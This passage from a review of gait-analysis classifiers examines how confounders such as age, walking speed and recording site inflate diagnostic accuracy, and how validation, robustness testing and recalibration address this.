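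Speed in turn alters almost every other gait measure. *Gait patterns during overground and virtual omnidirectional treadmill walking* found that it affected every measure tested except step width. With each extra metre per second, steps were 34 centimetres longer, people took about 40 more of them a minute, and double support, the share of the gait cycle spent on both feet, fell by 17 percentage points. By these figures, someone who walks 0.17 metres per second more slowly takes steps 6 centimetres shorter, takes 7 fewer a minute and has 3 percentage points more double support. A classifier can use all of these differences to detect slow walking, whatever its cause. It can do so even if speed is left out of the inputs, because speed can be calculated by multiplying step length by cadence.

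### An audit of 63 people

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested how far such shortcuts explain results on PhysioNet's recordings of neurodegenerative disease. The four groups differ in age, speed and sex as well as diagnosis. The median age is 35 for the controls, 47 for Huntington's disease, 62 for ALS and 68 for Parkinson's disease. Median speed is 1.33 metres per second for the controls and 0.98 for Parkinson's disease. Women make up 14 of the 16 controls but only 5 of the 15 Parkinson's patients.

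A random forest given 37 features of stride timing reached an average AUC of 0.832 (95 percent interval 0.759 to 0.904) on people outside its training data. To check that this was not luck, the team shuffled the diagnoses among the 63 people and retrained the model, repeating this 1,000 times. None of the retrained models did as well. But shuffling breaks the links between diagnosis and both age and gait, so this test cannot show which link the original model used.

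The simplest control is a baseline without gait data. The team trained models on age, sex, height, weight and body mass index, and tested them in the same way. These models scored 0.812. Age alone identified the Parkinson's patients better (0.832) than all 37 gait features did (0.699).

A baseline should be optimized as thoroughly as the model it is compared with. Wang and colleagues first used a random forest for the five variables and got only 0.751. Random forests divide people with a series of cut-offs, which works poorly for a few continuous variables. When the team tried four kinds of model on every set of inputs and kept the best, a linear model raised the baseline to 0.812.

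It is less clear what this baseline measures. The controls' median recorded height is 1.83 metres, although nearly all of them are women. About a quarter of the Parkinson's patients are recorded as 2 metres or taller. These heights are implausible, so the model may be using errors in the records, which would still be a shortcut but would have little to do with body size.

A baseline that performs as well as the gait model doesn't prove that the gait model uses the same information. In *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, for example, age alone identified Parkinson's disease with an AUC of 0.875, better than the voice model's 0.843. But among 129 people aged 60 to 80, for whom age was almost useless (0.568), the voice model still reached 0.787. To find out whether a model depends on a confounder, researchers have to remove the confounder or hold it constant.

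### Adjusting the features

Wang and colleagues removed the effects of age and speed as follows:

1. Set one person aside.
2. Using the other 62, fit a linear equation that predicts each gait feature from age and speed.
3. Subtract the predicted value from each person's actual value, which leaves the part that the equation does not explain.
4. Train the classifier on what is left.
5. Apply the same equations to the person set aside, and classify the result.

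As with scaling, the equations must be fitted only on people in the training set. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, which predicted sex from brain scans, found that this gave accuracy estimates closer to the accuracy on outside data than fitting the equations on everyone.

Adjustment lowered the gait model's AUC from 0.832 to 0.756. Deleting the nine features that depend most directly on speed, which measure average durations, percentages and rates, gave an AUC of 0.755. The table shows how well each set of inputs separated each group from the other three.

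| Inputs | Average AUC | Controls | Parkinson's | Huntington's | ALS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 gait features | 0.832 | 0.927 | 0.699 | 0.812 | 0.891 |
| Age, sex, height, weight, body mass index | 0.812 | 0.775 | 0.864 | 0.672 | 0.935 |
| Age and speed | 0.743 | 0.822 | 0.756 | 0.642 | 0.752 |
| 37 gait features, adjusted for age and speed | 0.756 | 0.727 | 0.679 | 0.804 | 0.815 |
| 28 gait features, without the nine duration features | 0.755 | 0.895 | 0.629 | 0.768 | 0.726 |
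| The same 28 features, in 28 people matched for age | 0.585 | 0.796 | 0.469 | 0.789 | 0.286 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that adjustment and feature deletion gave almost the same average result, but the results for individual diagnoses differed. Adjustment mainly worsened recognition of controls, while deleting features mainly worsened recognition of ALS. Doing both lowered the average to 0.703, so the two methods must remove partly different information.

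Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed in *Confound-leakage* that a linear adjustment followed by a non-linear model can also put the confounder into the features instead of removing it. In an extreme test on a bank's customer data, they treated the answer the model had to predict as the confounder and "removed" it. The AUC of a decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they shuffled the features beforehand to remove any useful information, the AUC rose from 0.48 to 0.99. The adjustment had shifted people's values by tiny amounts that depended on the answer, and a tree can split the data on tiny differences. Weaker, more realistic confounders also leaked into the features in some of their datasets.

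Random forests were among the models most prone to this. Wang and colleagues used one on their adjusted features, so their result of 0.756 may be too high. In a study of walking recorded by phone, Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that a random forest could still learn age from features they had adjusted for age. A more flexible equation is a risky remedy. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) warn in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* that it can fit chance patterns and so remove some of the signal that researchers want to keep.

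### Matching people by age

Matching avoids equations by comparing only people who are alike. Wang and colleagues picked 28 people and matched them by age in seven sets of four, with one person from each group in every set. The score of the model without duration features then fell to 0.585 (0.443 to 0.715), which is hard to distinguish from chance.

The full gait model still reached 0.791 on the same 28 people. Matching by age does not remove differences in speed, so the full model could still use speed, while the reduced model had lost its most direct measures of it. This suggests that, after matching by age, most of what the model can detect is related to slowness.

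Some of the fall to 0.585 may come from training on fewer people. When the team trained the full model on random groups of 25, without matching, its AUC averaged 0.731, about 0.1 lower than with everyone. They did not report the same check for the reduced model. Chyzhyk and colleagues propose a method that wastes less data. They choose test people among whom the confounder and the diagnosis are unrelated, and train on everyone else. If the two are very closely related overall, however, the method keeps choosing the same few test people.

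### The signal that survived

Huntington's disease was the exception. The model separated these patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.812 before adjustment and 0.804 after, and the model without duration features reached 0.789 in the age-matched group. Age and speed together gave only 0.642. The model relied mainly on irregular stride timing and weaker correlations between distant strides, which fits what Hausdorff and colleagues reported about the disease in the 1990s.

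This is the best evidence in the audit that stride timing can identify a particular disease, but it comes from 19 patients, only seven of whom were in the matched group. No one has repeated the test on other Huntington's patients. Measures of variability also tend to be poorly repeatable from one day to the next, so a signal that separates groups may still be inconsistent in an individual patient.

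### A second cohort, a different confounder

The team repeated the audit on 110 people from PhysioNet's Parkinson's collection, where patients and controls have similar ages (medians of 67 and 63) but different speeds (1.08 and 1.25 metres per second). Age alone now reached only 0.545, and the five body and demographic variables reached 0.465. Walking speed alone reached 0.746, compared with 0.828 for the 37 gait features.

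Deleting the nine duration features barely lowered the gait model's score (to 0.825), but adjusting for age and speed lowered it to 0.741. The other features must therefore have contained much of the same information about speed. In the first cohort, all 12 measures of variability were correlated with speed, but none of the ten measures of rhythm and long-range correlation were. Deleting the obvious features is not enough to make a model independent of speed.

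Other features from the same collection seem to add more information beyond speed. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *A Compact Stance-Indexed Anterior–Posterior COP Representation for Parkinson's Disease Classification*, measured how far forward under the foot the load was centred at five points during stance, and how much this differed between left and right. In 165 people, the classification scores were 0.772 with speed alone, 0.894 with these ten features, and 0.919 with both. How the load moves under the foot also depends on speed, but if the features measured only speed, adding them should not have helped this much. The audit's negative result is therefore about stride timing and may not apply to other kinds of gait data.

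### Whether to adjust for speed

Some researchers routinely adjust for speed. *Stance-phase kinematic descriptors differentiate clinical subgroups in women with moderate knee osteoarthritis* treats it as a confounder when comparing treatment groups. *Potential Markers of Progression in Idiopathic Parkinson's Disease*, a five-year study, found that most of its gait features depended on speed, and argues that researchers must account for this before they attribute a change to the disease. Adjusting for speed also makes practical sense, because a stopwatch can measure speed for almost nothing and a laboratory recording should provide information beyond it.

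Adjusting for walking speed can remove effects of the disease, because slowness is often a symptom. If Parkinson's disease makes someone slow, and being slow shortens their steps, then the short steps are an effect of Parkinson's. The adjustment subtracts that effect as if it were unrelated to the disease. It may also subtract effects that do not depend on speed, because the sickest patients tend to be the slowest and the equation cannot separate severity from speed.

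Shin and Lee (2026) encountered this problem in *Independent Associations of Stroke and Sarcopenia-Related Phenotype with Lower-Limb Strength and Gait*, which compared 33 stroke survivors with 66 controls of similar age, sex and size. The stroke survivors' gait clearly differed in timing and variability, but neither difference was detectable after adjustment for walking speed. Shin and Lee point out that this cannot show whether slow walking caused the differences or whether damage to the nervous system caused both the slow walking and the differences. Adjusting for speed would produce the same result in either case.

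Some gait differences remain after adjustment. In *Gait asymmetry, and bilateral coordination of gait during a six-minute walk test*, people with multiple sclerosis still differed in the asymmetry between their legs after adjustment for the distance they had walked, but they no longer differed significantly in stride variability. A feature that still differs after adjustment is good evidence of something beyond slowness, but one that no longer differs could be either a shortcut or a real symptom.

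Whether a classifier should use walking speed depends on what the clinic wants to know. Speed is legitimate evidence of whether someone walks normally for their age, but it is much less useful for deciding which disease they have, because many conditions slow people down. Using speed is also risky when a clinic follows one patient over time, since a treatment that only makes the patient walk faster could change the predicted diagnosis.

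Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by asking how much gait data improves a prediction based on speed alone, as Sifat and colleagues did, instead of what remains after they subtract speed. This keeps the part of the disease that shows up as slowness and still shows whether recording gait was useful. A fuller answer would need patients and controls matched for age and speed. Wang and colleagues report that no public dataset offers this for the diseases they studied. Matching would, however, tend to select mildly affected patients and unusually slow controls.

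### When the clinic predicts the diagnosis

The place of recording can be a confounder too. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (Sifat, Akter and colleagues, 2026), by the same team that studied foot pressure, examined WearGait-PD. The team used 159 measurements from a pressure-sensing walkway, available for 133 people from three sites.

| Site | People with Parkinson's | Controls | Average age |
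|---|---|---|---|
| JHOC | 49 | 0 | 66 |
| Bayview | 0 | 49 | 79 |
| VA-Seattle | 16 | 19 | 70 (Parkinson's), 68 (controls) |

Ranking people by site alone, with JHOC first, Seattle second and Bayview last, separates patients from controls with an AUC of 0.966. Of the 65 × 68 = 4,420 possible pairs of a patient and a control, this rule orders 4,116 correctly and ties on the 304 pairs within Seattle. In cross-validation, a model given only the site reached an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.882 for the gait model.

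Adding gait to site, age and sex did not improve the result (0.950 with gait, 0.953 without). This is weak evidence against gait, because site already determined every comparison except the 7 percent of pairs within Seattle.

Gait could also reveal the site where a person was tested. Among people with Parkinson's disease, the walkway measurements distinguished JHOC patients from Seattle patients with an AUC of 0.956, compared with 0.749 for age and sex. Among controls, the AUC was 0.883 for the walkway measurements and 0.848 for age and sex. The sites used the same equipment models and protocol, so the differences may come from who attended, how ill they were or how staff ran the sessions. The Bayview controls were on average 13 years older than the JHOC patients, so a model might wrongly learn to treat an elderly gait as a sign of health.

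A recognisable site does no harm if it is unrelated to the diagnosis. In the second cohort of Wang and colleagues, gait predicted the site with an AUC of 0.949, but both sites had similar proportions of patients and controls, so knowing the site did not help to predict the diagnosis.

Within-site testing removes the site difference by comparing only people recorded in the same place. Seattle was the only site with both groups. When the team trained and tested a model on the 35 Seattle participants, the AUC was 0.668 (0.477 to 0.836). A model trained on all 98 people from the other two sites and tested in Seattle reached 0.576 (0.375 to 0.770). With hurried walking, the same cross-site test gave an AUC of 0.487, no better than chance.

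Both tests put gait at a disadvantage. The Seattle model used 159 features but was trained on only about 28 people in each round. The transferred model was trained on more people, but site and diagnosis matched exactly in its training data, so nothing in that data could lead it to rely on signs of disease rather than differences between sites.

### How to read the wide intervals

The Seattle interval, 0.477 to 0.836, is consistent with either a useless classifier or a fairly good one, so it doesn't show that gait contains no sign of Parkinson's disease. It does exclude 0.882, the result from all three sites, which is good evidence that the three-site result overstates what this method achieved within one of them. The transferred model's interval also excludes 0.882.

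Comparisons between models need the same caution. In the first cohort of Wang and colleagues, the gait model was 0.020 better than the five body and demographic variables, with an interval from 0.086 worse to 0.120 better. The difference was not significant, but 63 people are too few to tell whether the two are equally good. In the second cohort, the interval for gait's advantage over speed ran from −0.023 to 0.189, so a substantial advantage is quite possible.

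The Seattle margin of error is about 0.18 on either side. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 13 times as many people, or roughly 450, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of people.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because both teams resampled people's finished predictions without retraining the models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals also don't account for the possibility that the model they chose as the best of several did well partly by luck.

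### Shuffling labels within groups

Ordinary label shuffling breaks every link with the diagnosis, while a restricted version keeps only its link with the confounder. In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018) applied the restricted version to 30-second walks that people with and without Parkinson's disease recorded on their phones. The controls were usually younger. The team sorted people into six groups by sex and age (young, middle-aged or senior) and shuffled the diagnoses only within each group. Older people were still more likely to have the label "Parkinson's", but among people of the same sex and similar age the label was now random. The team then retrained the model, tested it on shuffled test labels and repeated the process many times.

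The AUC was above 0.81 with the real labels and still about 0.7 with the shuffled ones, which the model could only have reached by using age and sex. The team estimated that without the influence of age and sex, the real model's AUC would be about 0.66. When they selected patients and controls of matching age and sex, the AUC with shuffled labels fell to 0.5, the level expected by chance, but the test set was much smaller. If the age groups used for shuffling are too broad, shuffling removes some of the effect of age, and the confounding looks smaller than it is.

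In their 2019 paper, Chaibub Neto and colleagues corrected the method. When the disease really does affect gait, the shuffled result is not a pure measure of the confounder. In the earlier example, age contributed 0.3 to the correlation, but shuffling within age groups would leave

$$g \times a + d \times a^2 = 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.372$$

The extra 0.072 comes from the disease. Age helps predict whether someone has the disease, and the disease affects their gait, so some of the disease's effect remains after the shuffling. The method would exaggerate the confounding in this example, and the estimate of 0.66 may be too low for the same reason.

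They now recommend checking whether the model's scores are still related to age among people with the same diagnosis, and to diagnosis among people of the same age. If adjusting the features worked, the scores should still be related to diagnosis but no longer to age. If matching worked, age and diagnosis should be unrelated in the test set.

The problem is much worse in WearGait-PD. When Sifat and colleagues shuffled diagnoses across all three sites, the AUC averaged 0.498. When they shuffled only within each site, it averaged 0.867, close to the 0.908 that the same simplified procedure gave with the real labels. But everyone at JHOC had Parkinson's disease and no one at Bayview did, so shuffling within sites left 98 of the 133 labels unchanged. The shuffled data therefore kept any real effect of the disease on those 98 people's gait, along with the effect of the site. A model can score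 highly even when the Seattle labels are random, but this test cannot separate the site's contribution to that score from the disease's.

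## Testing in new clinics and under changed recording conditions

Sifat and colleagues tested their WearGait-PD models on new people, but the results depended heavily on which clinics those people had attended. A clinic considering a classifier therefore needs evidence from sites that did not supply the training data. Researchers use the term "external validation" for several different tests, and a good result means something different in each.

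| Test | What happens to the model | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the study at a second clinic | Researchers train a new model there | The method works in both places |
| Leaving out one source of a pooled dataset | Researchers train on the other sources and test on that one, then rotate | The method carries over between these sources |
| Moving a fixed model | The model stays the same and runs on existing recordings from elsewhere | This model works on those recordings |
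| Prospective use | The model stays the same and runs on patients recorded for the purpose | This model works in something close to routine care |

The strict definition requires a fixed model and a data source that played no part in building it. Only moving a fixed model to a new setting and prospective use meet this definition, and many studies do neither. *GaitScreen*, which screens GaitRec's force curves for orthopaedic gait problems, and *An interpretable machine learning approach for predicting and grading hip osteoarthritis* both tested on people excluded from training, but each used only one dataset, as their authors acknowledge.

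### Madrid and Dublin

de Gorostegui, Zanin and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy, Irreversibility, and Time-Series Deep Learning of Kinematic and Kinetic Data*, both repeated a study and moved its models. They compared healthy children with idiopathic toe walkers, who walk on their toes for no known reason. Dublin had 96 healthy children and 58 toe walkers, and Madrid had 31 and 23. The laboratories used the same make of marker system and force plates and placed the markers in the same way. They differed in the number of cameras, the model of force plate and how often the plates took readings.

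The team first trained and tested separate models in each laboratory, using random Dublin subsets as small as the Madrid group for a fair comparison. Scores were similar in the two laboratories. The team then trained models in each laboratory and tested them in the other, and most scores fell clearly. They concluded that models developed in one laboratory cannot be used in the other, despite the similar equipment and protocols. Anyone who saw only the local results would have thought the method replicated well.

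Possible causes include calibration, data processing, walking distance and the children themselves. The Madrid toe walkers, for example, came from a study of children for whom specialists had ruled out surgery. The team's figures suggest walking speed may also have contributed. The table gives median speed in leg lengths per second.

| Laboratory | Healthy children | Toe walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin | 1.74 | 1.67 |
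| Madrid | 1.49 | 1.22 |

Healthy children in Madrid walked more slowly than toe walkers in Dublin. If a model learned in Dublin that slower walking suggests toe walking, it would mislabel most of Madrid's healthy children. The team found that speed was related to many of their features, but did not test whether it caused the failure. They also report only the share of correct labels, so we cannot tell whether the transferred models still generally scored toe walkers higher than healthy children. If they did, a new threshold might have corrected many of the errors.

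Wang and colleagues trained new models on their second cohort, so this was also a repeated study. It shows that speed can be a shortcut in other data too, but not how their first model would perform on the second cohort.

### Leaving out one source

PhysioNet's Parkinson's collection combines three earlier studies: Ga (47 usable participants), Ju (54) and Si (64). In their work on foot pressure, Sifat and colleagues held out each study in turn, selecting features and training only on the other two. They compared their results with those of an earlier gait model by Jin, tested on the same collection.

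| Model | AUC on Ga | AUC on Ju | AUC on Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten foot-pressure features | 0.837 | 0.937 | 0.946 |
| 35 features, including those ten | 0.807 | 0.932 | 0.867 |
| Jin's gait model | 0.845 | 0.500 | 0.833 |

The ten features did about as well on held-out studies (0.907 overall) as in ordinary cross-validation (0.894), while the larger set fell from 0.908 in cross-validation to 0.872 on held-out studies. Sifat and colleagues suggest that a larger set offers more chances to select features tied to one study's way of recording, but the confidence intervals overlap. These results are harder to compare with Jin's, because Jin's model also used age, weight, height, speed and the trial number, and Jin evaluated it differently. That model averaged 0.726 across the three studies but failed completely on one of them.

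These results are encouraging for the ten features, but all three studies used the same type of sensor in the same layout. Sifat and colleagues acknowledge that this is not external validation. Researchers have also reused this collection heavily, which is another reason for caution.

Good results on cohorts left out of training may not predict results at new sites. In *More Motion Is Not Always Better Motion*, Caiola and Weitz (2026) trained a system to grade the severity of Parkinson's gait from 0 (normal) to 3. They used *Care-PD* (Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a collection of nine cohorts, four of which have clinical grades and together contain 2,950 walks. They compared versions of the system by leaving out one cohort at a time, then submitted versions to a competition whose organisers scored them on hidden recordings from sites absent from the training data.

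Giving the system six simulated camera views instead of two raised its F1 score by 0.044 on left-out cohorts but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.52 on the hidden sites. Retraining part of the network raised the score by 0.030 on left-out cohorts but also lowered it to 0.52 on the hidden sites. A team without access to the hidden data would have chosen one of these worse versions. The left-out comparison used only four cohorts and excluded grade 3 because only two of them contained it. Each hidden score comes from a single evaluation, so small differences may be due to chance. The 0.58 is probably slightly optimistic, since it was the best score among more than 20 versions.

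Other models have also performed poorly in new settings. Santos and colleagues' force estimators failed when swapped between laboratories, and the WearGait-PD model trained on data from two sites scored close to chance at the third. Even a successful transfer is of limited use if the new data lack the difficult cases. *A Dual-Task Gait Fusion Framework for Classifying Parkinson's Disease Severity* describes a model developed on WearGait-PD and tested on PhysioNet recordings made with different sensors during a different walking task. The researchers classed no one in the PhysioNet group as mild, so the test could not show whether the model recognises mild disease in new data.

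### A model fixed before the new patients

*Development and Prospective Validation of Wearable Sensor-Based Gait Metric* comes closest to clinical use. The researchers recorded 71 people with a leg amputation and seven without, using four motion sensors around the knees. Five physiotherapists watched videos of the walks and marked three faults: too little time standing on the prosthesis, lifting the prosthetic foot too early and bending the prosthetic knee too little. The team trained one classifier for each fault and one for walking without faults, then combined their outputs into a score between 0 and 1:

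$$\text{score} = \frac{f_{\text{no fault}} - \max(f_{\text{balance}}, f_{\text{toe}}, f_{\text{knee}}) + 1}{2}$$

The team held 14 people out of training one at a time, and the F1 scores for their single steps ranged from 0.92 to 1.00. A majority vote over each person's steps always matched the physiotherapists' judgment.

The team then applied the models, unchanged, to patients at several US military and veterans' clinics. The score correlated with walking speed (0.675), a clinical test of mobility (0.674) and the time taken for the Timed Up and Go test (−0.522). These results support it as a general measure of walking ability, but they do not show that the classifiers still identified the right faults, because the study does not compare their labels with physiotherapists' labels in the new clinics. Several inputs depend on speed, so timing patients with a stopwatch might provide some of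 the same information.

Of the 120 people enrolled, only 83 wore the sensors during the walking test and received a score, and the other 37 may have differed from them. The average score was 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A score of 0.5 means the evidence for a fault equals the evidence against one, so a typical patient is close enough to that threshold that a small shift between visits could reverse the result. The researchers did not measure how much the score changes when a patient whose condition has not changed is tested again.

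### Changing one condition at a time

A test in a new clinic changes the patients, staff, equipment and software together, so a failure is hard to explain. Robustness testing keeps the patient's condition the same and changes one part of the recording. Researchers can simulate some of these changes in existing data but need new recordings for others.

| Change | Imitating it in existing data | Recording it |
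|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | Compare a person's slower and faster walks | Ask for slow, comfortable and fast walks |
| Footwear | No good substitute | Record barefoot walks and walks in two pairs of shoes |
| Walking aid | No good substitute | Record walks with and without it, if safe |
| Marker placement | Move one marker's coordinates by a centimetre and recalculate the joint angles | Have a second assessor remove and replace the markers |
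| Camera angle | Rotate a three-dimensional recording and project it onto a new image | Film one walk with several cameras |
| Sensor position | Rotate the sensor's signals | Take the sensor off and strap it on again |
| Missing data | Delete strides or sensor channels | Log every failed recording and its cause |
| Software version | Process the same raw files with both versions | No new recording needed |

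*Markerless Video-Based Gait Analysis for Motor Phenotyping in Individuals with Schizophrenia* proposes a sensible order for testing, although the study did none of these tests. Researchers would first repeat recordings without changing anything, then vary the camera, lighting and operator, and finally test at other sites. The unchanged repeats provide the baseline. For example, if a person's scores typically differ by 0.6 between two walks in the same shoes and by 1.0 between walks in different shoes, the change of shoes contributed $\sqrt{1.0^2 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$, assuming the effects are independent. Researchers should vary the order of conditions between people, because gait also shifts during a visit. They also need to check that the classifier still detects disease, since a program that gives everyone the same label would pass any robustness test.

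The schizophrenia study also shows why camera changes affect some features more than others. Distances in pixels change with the camera's resolution and position. Knee angles change with the viewpoint but not when the image is resized. Timing depends mainly on an accurate frame rate. The study's decision tree first splits people by whether the ankle moved more than 322.2 pixels across the image. If a clinic filmed the same walk at twice the resolution, the movement would cover twice as many pixels, and many people could end up in the wrong branch.

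Caiola and Weitz filmed five healthy volunteers on a smartphone, once walking normally and once pushing an office chair as a walking aid. The average predicted grade rose from about 1.5 to 2.9 or more with the chair. Grade 3 on the rating scale is reserved for people who use a walking aid, so the researchers regard the increase as correct. But the volunteers did not need the chair, and a clinic that gives patients a walking frame as a precaution could raise their predicted severity in the same way.

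Even without the chair, the volunteers scored about a grade above the average for clinic patients whom raters had graded 0. The system had probably trained on those patients' walks, which would make the difference look larger, but normal walking should not score 1.5. Speed, camera position and age could all help explain the high scores. The choice of movement-reconstruction software mattered much less. When two programs processed the same ten videos, the predicted grades differed by 0.11 on average and by 0.33 at most.

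Sifat and colleagues simulated faults in the 16 force sensors under the feet. Their 35-feature model had an AUC of 0.908 with clean data. It fell to 0.881 when each sensor read too high or too low by a random factor, typically 20 percent. With one failed sensor it was 0.858, and with two it was 0.802. The faults distorted features that compare the left and right feet the most. With one failed sensor, these features' correlation with their clean values was 0.54 to 0.62, compared with 0.83 to 0.97 for features that measure where the load is. Yet one of the left-right features was among the two selected most often for the model, so a feature that is useful with clean data can be unreliable when sensors fail. Real faults may reduce performance more, because the simulated ones did not affect how footsteps were detected.

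### Why random noise is a poor substitute for another visit

The amputee study also tested its classifiers by adding independent random noise to every feature, with a typical size of 0.25 to 2 times the feature's standard deviation. Accuracy fell gradually, by about 27 percent at one standard deviation and 36 percent at two. The researchers describe this as a stress test that does not reproduce all the effects of sensor placement or everyday walking.

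Between two walks in the same session, the features had ICCs of 0.85 to 0.99, which puts the standard error of measurement at roughly 0.10 to 0.39 standard deviations. Only the lowest noise levels in the test were similar in size to the variation between two such walks. Variation between visits could be larger, but the study did not measure it.

Noise of the right size can still have the wrong pattern, because real changes in gait affect many joints and forces together. For example, a person who takes longer steps at the same rate must walk faster. Independent noise can lengthen the steps and lower the speed without lowering the step rate, which produces a stride that nobody could take.

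They also last through a session, so averaging many steps does not reduce them the way it reduces independent noise. Testing with independent noise can therefore make a classifier that combines many steps look more robust than it is. It can also make a classifier look too fragile, because noise at every point of a smooth force curve produces jitter that the laboratory's filter would normally remove. A neural network may respond badly to this jitter but would never receive it in a clinic.

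A more realistic simulation draws one shift for a whole session and adds it to every stride:

$$\tilde{x}_{st} = x_{st} + d_s, \qquad d_s \sim N(0, \Sigma)$$

Here $x_{st}$ is the list of features for stride $t$ of session $s$, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features shift together between sessions when a person's condition is unchanged. Estimating $\Sigma$ requires many repeated sessions of real people. Burdack and colleagues recorded 42 people six times each, which gives only $42 \times 5 = 210$ independent differences between sessions, too few to determine how 606 points on the force curves vary together. Those people were also healthy, and their sessions all took place on one day.

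Anyone with enough repeated sessions can run the classifier on them directly. This tests it on combinations of changes that nobody thought to simulate, without assuming how those changes are distributed. The most useful test would record patients on several days over a period too short for their condition to change.

### Preprocessing choices

Burdack and colleagues compared ways of preparing force data in a 2020 experiment. Filtering raised the average F1 score from 36.2 to 39.6 percent. Reducing each curve to 11 points gave 32.8 percent, compared with 40.4 for 101 points and 40.6 for 1,001. Principal component analysis, which replaces the points of a curve with fewer combinations of them that capture most of the variation, gave 46.5 percent, compared with 39.4 for the full curves.

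These figures do not show which choices are best for diagnosis, because the classifiers had to recognise the session in which a healthy person had walked, and a diagnostic classifier should ignore differences between a person's sessions. A method that makes sessions easier to recognise could make a patient's diagnosis less stable. In newer work on a diagnostic task, de Gorostegui and colleagues found that their network did best with about 20 to 30 points per gait cycle, and slightly worse with more than 100.

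Each team preprocessed its training and test data in the same way. But a laboratory may update its software, or another laboratory may use the model with a different filter. To test the effect of such a change, researchers could train a classifier on walks filtered at one cut-off, then run it on new people's walks, filtering each walk once at that cut-off and once at another. Any change in a person's label would come only from the processing.

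### More varied training data

Augmentation adds altered or additional examples to the training data so that the model learns to tolerate variation. Developers might rotate the sensor signals slightly or include walks from another source. This prepares the model only for the changes they chose. If an artificial change resembles a symptom of the disease, the model may also learn to ignore that symptom.

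Caiola and Weitz tested the effect of adding recordings. They first trained part of their system on general recordings of human movement, without using severity grades. Without extra walking data, a single network scored 0.51 on the hidden sites. With each of six different selections of walks from WearGait-PD, the scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.53, and only one selection improved the result. Adding a large set of synthetic movement gave 0.43. When they added walks from a third site to the best selection, the full system's score fell from 0.58 to 0.50, although it learned from 178 people instead of 120.

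The four selections made up of complete walks scored higher the more hurried walking they contained. Caiola and Weitz infer that the system needed examples of both slow and fast walking. Four results would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, so the explanation is plausible but not well established. It also suggests that the system relied on differences in walking speed, since its AUC for telling grade 0 from grade 1 fell from 0.63 to 0.47 when they compared walks of similar speed.

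Another option is to train on data from several laboratories. When de Gorostegui and colleagues mixed the Madrid and Dublin data, their network labelled 75 percent of children correctly from forces and 92 percent from joint angles. They suggest that such a model keeps only the information common to both laboratories. The network could instead have learned to recognise each laboratory and apply a separate rule to its data. Telling these explanations apart would require data from a third laboratory.

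*GaitFM* (2026) describes a foundation model for wearable sensors that accepts different sensor positions and combinations without retraining. This would help a clinic with fewer sensors than the developers had. To be robust, the model must also give nearly the same answer for the same patient with each combination.

### Harmonisation between sites

Harmonisation adjusts the data so that different sites have similar averages, and often a similar spread. This works well if the sites differ only in their equipment, but it can remove part of the disease signal if they also treat different kinds of patients.

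Subtracting each clinic's average from a gait feature can make a classifier miss more patients at clinics where most people have the disease. Suppose a feature averages 0 in healthy people and 1 in patients, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. A threshold of 0.5 detects 84 percent of patients. At a general clinic where half the people are patients, the average is 0.5, so subtracting it moves the threshold to 0 and detection stays at 84 percent. At a specialist clinic where 90 percent are patients, the average is 0.9. Subtracting it leaves the patients with an average of 0.1, and the threshold of 0 detects only 58 percent of them. At the WearGait-PD site where everyone had Parkinson's disease, subtracting the site's average would remove the average effect of the disease completely.

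Caiola and Weitz had poor results with a similar method. Their score on the hidden data fell from 0.58 to 0.52 when they recentred the features within each estimated site, and to about 0.50 when they recentred everyone together. A separate model that used harmonised joint-rotation measures scored 0.41, but they did not report the same model without harmonisation, so harmonisation may not have caused the low score.

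Using healthy people to estimate the difference between sites avoids confusing it with differences in patient mix, but healthy groups can differ too, as the walking speeds in Madrid and Dublin show. Having the same volunteers walk in both laboratories would be better.

### Local recalibration

A clinic can also adjust the model using data from its own patients. The smallest change is a new threshold, which can help if every score at the clinic is too high or too low, but not if the model ranks people badly. For example, no threshold would have made Jin's model useful on the study where its AUC was 0.500.

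Retraining on local patients can change the ranking, but it needs more data and a careful test. *Gait Disorder Assessment Based on a Large-Scale Clinical Trial* (2025) describes a classifier that detects gait disorders from the way a walking person disturbs WiFi signals. The researchers trained it on signals simulated from videos of 78 people, then adapted it with real WiFi recordings of 12 people and tested it on the other 89, so adaptation and testing used different people. They repeated the adaptation and testing with eight random choices of the 12 and averaged the results, which makes the result less dependent on who was chosen.

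However, a clinic gets only one such group. The average score of 12 people has a typical error of $1/\sqrt{12} = 0.29$ standard deviations, so a threshold based on it could be noticeably wrong. Recalibration also makes the classifier different from the one in the published study, so the clinic needs to test the new version on local patients whose data were not used to recalibrate it, and to check it again when the equipment or software changes.

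## What explanations of a prediction can and cannot show

A test in a new clinic shows how often a classifier is right, but not which parts of a recording it relies on. Two classifiers may label the same patients correctly even though one responds to a stiff knee and the other to slow walking. Many researchers therefore want an explanation with each prediction, and some treat this as a condition for clinical use.

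### Why clinicians and developers want explanations

In *Trustworthy Visual Analytics in Clinical Gait Analysis*, Rind, Unglaube and colleagues (2022) argue that clinicians distrust a classifier when they cannot tell whether it uses clinically relevant features or a bias in the data, such as a difference in walking speed or a misplaced marker. Suppose a program labels a child's walk "crouch gait", in which the knees stay too bent during stance. If the program also shows that it relied on the knee angle, a clinician can look at the knee curve and agree or disagree. If it relied on a spike recorded when a foot landed half off the force plate, the clinician can reject the label. Developers can make the same check and correct a model that depends on an artefact before anyone uses it on patients.

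The explanation is usually an attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it pushed the model towards its prediction. Most attribution methods are post hoc, meaning researchers apply them after training the model.

### How attribution methods work

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a neural network's output and divides it among the inputs. Each neuron in the network multiplies the values it receives by learned weights and adds them up, and many networks then replace negative totals with zero. *Explainable AI for gait speed analysis from multimodal data fusion* describes how LRP goes backwards through these layers, sharing out each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it. Under the common ε-rule, neuron $j$ receives

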